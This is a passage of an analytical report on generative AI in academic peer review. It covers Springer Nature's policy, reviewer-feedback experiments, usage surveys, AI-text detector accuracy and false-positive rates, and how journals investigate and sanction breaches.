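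For example, one reviewer had asked only, "How is the performance on Llama?", referring to a family of LLMs. The reviewer got feedback from the system that the paper seemed to report results for Llama 2, with a question about what else the reviewer wanted to know. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 and named a dataset.

Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group, so about a third of the revisions might have happened anyway. Those who revised after receiving suggestions added 80 words on average. This overstates the effect of the feedback, because reviewers who submitted early, and were perhaps more conscientious, were more likely to revise. Across everyone selected for feedback, including those who ignored it, reviews grew by 14 words more than in the control group.

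Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these reviews from those where the reviewer adopted most of the suggestions, so the result shows the feedback at its best. Overall, reviewers adopted only 17.7% of the suggestions.

The feedback also made discussions slightly longer. When a reviewer had been selected for feedback, authors' replies were 6% longer and reviewers' answers to them were 5.5% longer. As at ICML, AI changed decisions less than it changed the text of reviews. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

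This way of using AI fits Springer Nature's rule well because the reviewer judges the paper first, and Thakkar and colleagues designed the system not to add new ideas to the review. The system took about a minute and cost about 50 cents per review, so a large publisher could afford it. But the results provide little evidence about the assistant that Springer Nature is testing, because that assistant could influence reviewers before they have formed a judgement.

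### Evidence from journals

Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI policies at a journal. The evidence for journals comes from surveys, AI detectors and reviewers' declarations, none of which can isolate the effect of a rule.

Two surveys from the spring of 2025 gave very different estimates of how many reviewers use AI. Frontiers surveyed 1,645 active researchers worldwide and found that 53% of reviewers used AI tools, according to Research Information's *Most peer reviewers now use AI*. Ng, Bhavsar and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes and perceptions toward the use of artificial intelligence chatbots*, found that 70.3% of medical journal reviewers had never used a chatbot for peer review.

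The difference may be partly geographical. NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026) reports that in Frontiers' survey, use ranged from 31% in North America to 77% in China. Nearly three quarters of Ng and colleagues' respondents worked in the Americas or Europe. Medical reviewers may also be more careful because manuscripts can contain patients' data. The surveys' wording may matter too, since "AI tools" is a broader term than "chatbot". Neither figure is very reliable, because only 1.9% of the people whom Ng and colleagues reached by email responded, and Frontiers, which develops AI tools, has an interest in a high figure.

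IOP Publishing, a physics publisher, doesn't let reviewers use generative AI to write any part of a report. According to UKSG, about a third of the 348 researchers in its survey said they used AI to support peer review. Not all of them were breaking the rule, since AI can help with a review without writing any of it. Most also said they would be uncomfortable if a reviewer used AI to assess a paper they had written.

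Direct evidence also comes from *Nature Communications*, a Springer Nature journal. In *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, Shen and Wang (2026) trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and AI-written imitations of them, then applied it to samples from later years. The detector flagged none of the 348 reviews from 2022, 8 of the 460 from 2024 (1.7%) and 50 of the 406 from 2025 (12.3%). At ICLR, the flagged share reached 20% in 2025.

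The 12.3% isn't a rate of rule-breaking, because some of these reviewers could have followed Springer Nature's old rules, which were in force at the time. For example, a reviewer could have asked an LLM to turn notes into a report without uploading the manuscript, and then declared it. The detector was trained to recognise reviews written entirely by AI, so it would probably miss most reviews that AI had only polished. It was also trained on AI text from a single LLM, so it may perform worse on text from others. Shen and Wang's estimate is therefore rough, but the sharp rise after 2024 is hard to explain without a real increase in AI use.

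HighWire Press' *AI and Peer Review* describes an analysis of 29,544 reviews from the journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). AI text in the reviews became much more common after the release of ChatGPT. Detections fell by half when the journals banned AI, but soon began to rise again. In 2024, 5% of reports probably contained LLM text, according to *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

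Evanko, who works for the AACR, concluded that journal policies can have a limited impact. HighWire Press goes further and argues that the ban only made AI use less visible, but that doesn't follow, since the detector still found it. Without similar journals that had no ban, it is also impossible to tell how much further AI use would have risen without one. The ICML experiment did include a comparison without a ban, and there the ban slightly reduced the share of reviews with signs of AI.

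The JAMA Network's medical journals require reviewers to say whether they used AI. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues studied the answers at 13 of these journals. HighWire Press reports that editors rated reviews with declared AI use about the same as the others. Reviewers who declared AI use took slightly longer to return their reports, 12.6 days on average compared with 11.8. Those days can include time when the reviewer wasn't working on the report, so the figures are consistent with the time savings that ICML's reviewers reported. Any reviewers who hid their AI use would be counted as non-users, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of undeclared use.

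Springer Nature's new rule relies partly on universities to guide reviewers and approve tools, but few seem ready to do this. In Ng and colleagues' survey, only 7.1% of respondents said their institution had a policy on using chatbots in peer review, and 57.3% said it had none. Only 13% said their institution offered training, although 60.7% wanted some. These answers are from 2025, and more universities may have introduced policies or training since.

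## How can a journal find and deal with breaches?

Springer Nature's AI policy has no penalties of its own. Under compliance for red uses, *Springer Nature journal policies* lists only "Not permitted". Breaches that editors report go through the company's existing integrity processes, whose rules mostly cover older problems such as plagiarism, invented data and doctored images.

### What the existing processes allow

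Under *Ethical responsibilities of authors*, the journal or publisher investigates a suspicion according to COPE's guidelines. If the concerns seem valid, it contacts the authors and gives them a chance to respond. It may then reject a manuscript that is still under consideration. For a published article, *Corrections, Retractions and Matters Arising* gives four options:

- An editor's note tells readers that the journal is looking into a concern. It appears only on the article's web page.
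- An expression of concern warns of serious doubts about the paper's integrity, and databases such as PubMed index it.
- A correction fixes an error that doesn't substantially invalidate the conclusion.
- A retraction is for a paper whose conclusions the editor no longer trusts. The paper stays online, with a watermark.

The publisher may also inform the author's institution. In *Act with integrity*, Springer Nature reserves the right to report serious cases to employers or local authorities, and to stop dealing with people who break its standards seriously or repeatedly. These measures apply to all researchers who engage with the company. They are probably the strongest sanctions against reviewers, who have no article to retract.

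The right response is less clear when a paper is sound but its authors hid their use of AI. Springer Nature's test for retraction is whether the editor still has confidence in the paper, but the publisher also follows COPE, whose 2025 guidelines recommend retraction for misrepresentation. Retraction Watch reported in *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that COPE's examples include fraud, identity theft and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)". A journal that took this literally could retract a paper because its author didn't declare that a chatbot had corrected the punctuation. In that case, a correction that adds the missing declaration would be enough. Retraction is much easier to justify if the authors hid that an LLM had supplied the main analysis.

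Springer Nature describes retraction as a neutral way to correct the literature, not a punishment, but an author's employer may still punish them. In December 2025, Springer Nature's journal *China Population and Development Studies* retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong because AI had invented some of the references. 李 and 梅 (2026) report in *谁的锅？* that the corresponding author stepped down as associate dean, and that the University of Hong Kong said the first author, a doctoral student, would go through its disciplinary procedures.

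### Which breaches leave evidence?

| Breach | What a journal can check | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| AI named as an author | The byline | Nothing |
| Invented reference | Whether the cited work exists | Whether AI invented it |
| Manipulated image | The original file | Whether AI or ordinary software changed it |
| Review delegated to an LLM | Mistakes, such as criticism of an experiment that isn't in the paper | Who formed the judgement |
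| Manuscript pasted into a public chatbot | Usually nothing | Whether it happened |
| Undisclosed help with the reasoning | The author's prompts and notes, if any survive | Whether it happened |

A journal can act on an invented reference without knowing whether AI was involved, because an author is responsible for a false reference whatever its origin. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reported that Taylor & Francis had retracted an editorial from the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*. The journal's editors had written it and couldn't explain how the fake references got there.

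An otherwise permitted use of AI can also lead to this kind of breach. 李 and 梅 describe a commentary that the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* retracted in July 2026. The authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of database numbers into formatted references and hadn't checked the result. Most of the dozen or so references couldn't be found in public databases. (The authors had also used AI to make a figure, against the journal's rules.) Springer Nature lets authors generate references with AI if they make sure the citations are accurate, so at one of its journals the breach would have been failing to check them.

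Clear evidence doesn't guarantee quick action, although Springer Nature says in *Editorial policies* that it has a responsibility "to act quickly" on challenges to published work. In November 2025 its *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* published an article that criticised PubPeer, a website where researchers comment on published papers. PubPeer commenters soon found five references that didn't seem to exist. Another fake reference credited Ivan Oransky, a cofounder of Retraction Watch, with a *Nature* article he hadn't written. Springer Nature flagged the article that month, but Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) found that the journal hadn't updated it by 4 November 2026.

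The article's last author was the journal's editor-in-chief, according to Retraction Watch's *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025). The policy relies on editors to report breaches, which works badly when the editor is also an author. By contrast, the journal that published the Hong Kong paper retracted it within about two months, after the corresponding author asked it to.

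Springer Nature doesn't seem to have announced any sanction under the new framework so far. That isn't surprising after three months, since many papers submitted in September are still under review.

### What Springer Nature's screening finds

In 2025 Springer Nature's AI tools flagged 25,000 papers for "issues such as image manipulation, fake references and fabricated text", according to *Springer Nature embraces AI tools across the publishing process*. This figure doesn't measure AI use, because people doctored images and made up references long before ChatGPT, and a paper whose authors used an LLM carefully might show none of these problems. The company doesn't say how many of the papers were flagged correctly or what happened to them.

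Springer Nature received over 3.1 million submissions that year, according to its *Research Integrity* page. If all the flagged papers were submissions, they made up about 0.8% of the total. The company retracted 1,462 articles in 2025 and 1,535 in the first half of 2026. These figures can't show whether AI misuse is growing either, because they cover every kind of problem and 57% of the 2025 retractions were of papers published before 2024.

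The automated checks look for problems such as duplicate submissions, citations of retracted papers and odd phrases, and a person verifies the decisions. Another tool looks for irrelevant references. If a manuscript has several, integrity staff check it by hand and decide whether it should be withdrawn, according to Research Information's *Springer Nature adds new research integrity AI tool*. A third tool, originally called Geppetto, divides a manuscript into sections and scores each for signs of AI-generated nonsense. High scores go to human assessors. Knowledgespeak reports that the tool has caught hundreds of fraudulent submissions.

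All of these tools check for bad work, so they will probably catch careless or fraudulent authors. They are much less likely to catch an author who has an LLM do a competent analysis and presents it as their own, because nothing is wrong with the text.

Some bad work still gets published. In early 2026 a hospital librarian told Springer Nature that one of its published papers had a "preposterous number" of fake references, and the publisher said it would investigate. Rejected manuscripts can still be published, too. Retraction Watch also reported on a paper that was rejected for its use of AI and later appeared almost unchanged in the journal *World of Media*.

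### Why a detector's score can't show a breach

An AI detector estimates whether an LLM wrote a text, but Springer Nature's rules mostly depend on what the LLM was asked to do and whether a person made the judgement. Suppose one reviewer writes a report and has an LLM polish it (green), another has an LLM expand some notes and checks the result (amber), and a third asks an LLM for the whole review (red). The three reports may look much the same.

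An AI detector can flag the wrong reviewer. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, compare two reviewers. One writes a report and has an LLM correct the English. The other pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot but writes every word of the review. Only the second breaks the usual rules, but a detector is more likely to flag the first.

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI detectors misjudge peer reviews. They started with 3,499 conference reviews from 2017 or earlier, which people must have written without an LLM. They then had LLMs polish these reviews, expand their main points or write new reviews of the same papers, for a total of 50,156 reviews. Of the five detectors they tested, the two commercial ones, Pangram and GPTZero, did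 best.

| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written entirely by an LLM, and detected | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Written by a person, but labelled "AI" | 0% | 1% |
| Written by a person and polished by an LLM, but labelled "AI" | 3.1% | 3.4% |

Both detectors also have a "mixed" label, which would have suited the polished reviews better. The best of the three open-source detectors caught only 70% of the fully AI-written reviews and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the polished ones. The results for unpolished human reviews may be too favourable, because Pangram and GPTZero may have been trained on those reviews.

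Small error rates matter when a publisher handles many reviews. If a detector had a false-positive rate of 1%, a publisher that treated every flag as proof would wrongly accuse 100 of 10,000 honest reviewers. If all 10,000 had used an LLM to polish their reports, which Springer Nature permits, Pangram's rate of 3.1% would raise the number of false accusations to 310.

Saha and colleagues conclude that journals can't currently enforce a rule that lets reviewers use AI only to polish their reviews. This is a serious disadvantage of rules that allow some uses of AI and forbid others. A total ban is easier to enforce, because a polished review that a detector flags has broken the rule. A journal with a ban would still miss many polished reviews, but those are minor breaches.

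Springer Nature's rules are even harder to enforce than a rule that allows only polishing, because they allow more. In one part of their test, Saha and colleagues had an LLM expand key points averaging 163 words into reviews averaging 679, and counted these reviews as violations. At Springer Nature, a reviewer who did this with a secure tool, checked the result and disclosed it might fall within the amber category, so even a correct "AI" label wouldn't show a breach.

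Reviewers who polish their reports with an LLM can reduce their risk of a false accusation by telling it to preserve the content and by not giving it the paper. When the prompt lacked that instruction, or when the LLM had the paper, it sometimes added new points, and detectors flagged the result significantly more often. Some of those flags were arguably fair, because the LLM had done more than polish.

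Detectors may work better on whole papers, which contain many passages to test. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, rejected 178 submissions to its 2026 track for position papers, or 18.4%, because Pangram had flagged too much of their text. The organisers also considered the authors' declarations and patterns in the submissions. Saha and colleagues think a merely polished paper is unlikely to have over half its passages flagged if the detector's errors are independent. But they may not be, since one author's style could cause false flags on every page. And the NeurIPS decisions depended on the amount of AI text, whereas Springer Nature's colours depend mainly on what the AI did.

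### Detection tied to a journal's own rules

In September 2026, Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia proposed that journals ask whether the evidence fits a permitted way of working better than a forbidden one, rather than whether AI wrote the text. The test would consider the journal's rule, the person's role and task, and any evidence beyond the text, such as a declaration or a tool's log.

They also show why a flag means little unless the journal knows how common breaches are. In their example, a conference receives 20,000 submissions and its detector catches 80% of the authors who broke the rule.

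| Authors who broke the rule | False-positive rate | Rule-breakers flagged | Innocent authors flagged | Innocent share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 800 | 190 | 19% |
| 1% | 1% | 160 | 198 | 55% |
| 1% | 5% | 160 | 990 | 86% |

The detector is equally good in the first two rows, but most of the accusations in the second row are false because there are fewer rule-breakers. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia also cite evidence that detectors' errors fall more heavily on people who write English as a second language. Springer Nature's permission to polish text helps these people most.

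Under the proposal, a journal would set a limit on false accusations before it looked at any cases. It would test its detector on texts that researchers had produced in known ways, some permitted and some forbidden. The detector's report would then give a probability and state its limits, rather than give a verdict. For instance, the report might give a 38% chance of forbidden drafting and note that the detector is unreliable for reviews under 300 words. It could also state that there isn't enough evidence to say.

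Better evidence of how people used AI would help journals more than a better detector. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want declarations that name the task, the tool, the stage of the work and the person who checked the result. They also want reviewers to use approved tools that keep a log, so a journal can look up what happened instead of guessing from the prose. The assistant that Springer Nature is building with Google DeepMind could provide this log. But reviewers may also use their universities' tools, whose records the publisher can't see, so AI-like text with no matching log wouldn't show that anyone had broken a rule.

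The proposal is still only a framework, and Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia admit that it is hard to carry out. People hide their tools, and detailed logs expose how they think. Recording reviewers' keystrokes would help a journal detect AI use, but it would invade the reviewers' privacy. A detector can also enforce the rules only if they clearly separate permitted from forbidden ways of working. Springer Nature's rules don't yet do this, since it is uncertain whether a reviewer may ask a secure chatbot to list a paper's weaknesses.

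### What to do with a suspicion

For now, an editor who suspects undeclared AI use will probably do best to ask the authors about it politely. Zhou and Soulière (2025), in *From Detection to Disclosure*, advise editors to "query but don't accuse". The editor tells the authors that the manuscript has features consistent with AI use, asks whether they used any, and has them update the declaration. Zhou and Soulière advise against rejecting a paper on suspicion alone, though an editor may reject it if the authors can't resolve the concern. They treat a detector's score as a hint that justifies looking for other signs, such as fake references, manipulated images or suspicious email addresses.

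Asking authors about their AI use works well when they have misunderstood the rules, which is common. It works less well when they are willing to lie, because the editor may have no evidence to contradict them. The editor can still ask for the data and ask why they chose a particular analysis, and being unable to explain that choice is a problem whether or not AI was involved.

Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia suggest a similar series of steps: no action, a request for clarification, a request for structured disclosure, an investigation by a person, and finally a sanction. The standard of evidence rises at each step, and a detector's report alone is never enough for a sanction. The accused person can see the report and contest it. Springer Nature already gives authors a chance to respond, but its AI policy has no such guarantee for reviewers.

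Conferences can punish reviewers more severely than journals can. Kim and colleagues note that ICML 2026 rejected papers submitted by reviewers it found in breach of its AI rules. This strongly deters reviewers who have papers under review, but it can also hurt co-authors who did nothing wrong. Most journal reviewers have no paper that the journal could reject, so it can do little more than discard the report, stop inviting the reviewer and, in a serious case, inform the employer. Informing the employer could damage a career, and a detector's score is far too weak as evidence to justify that.
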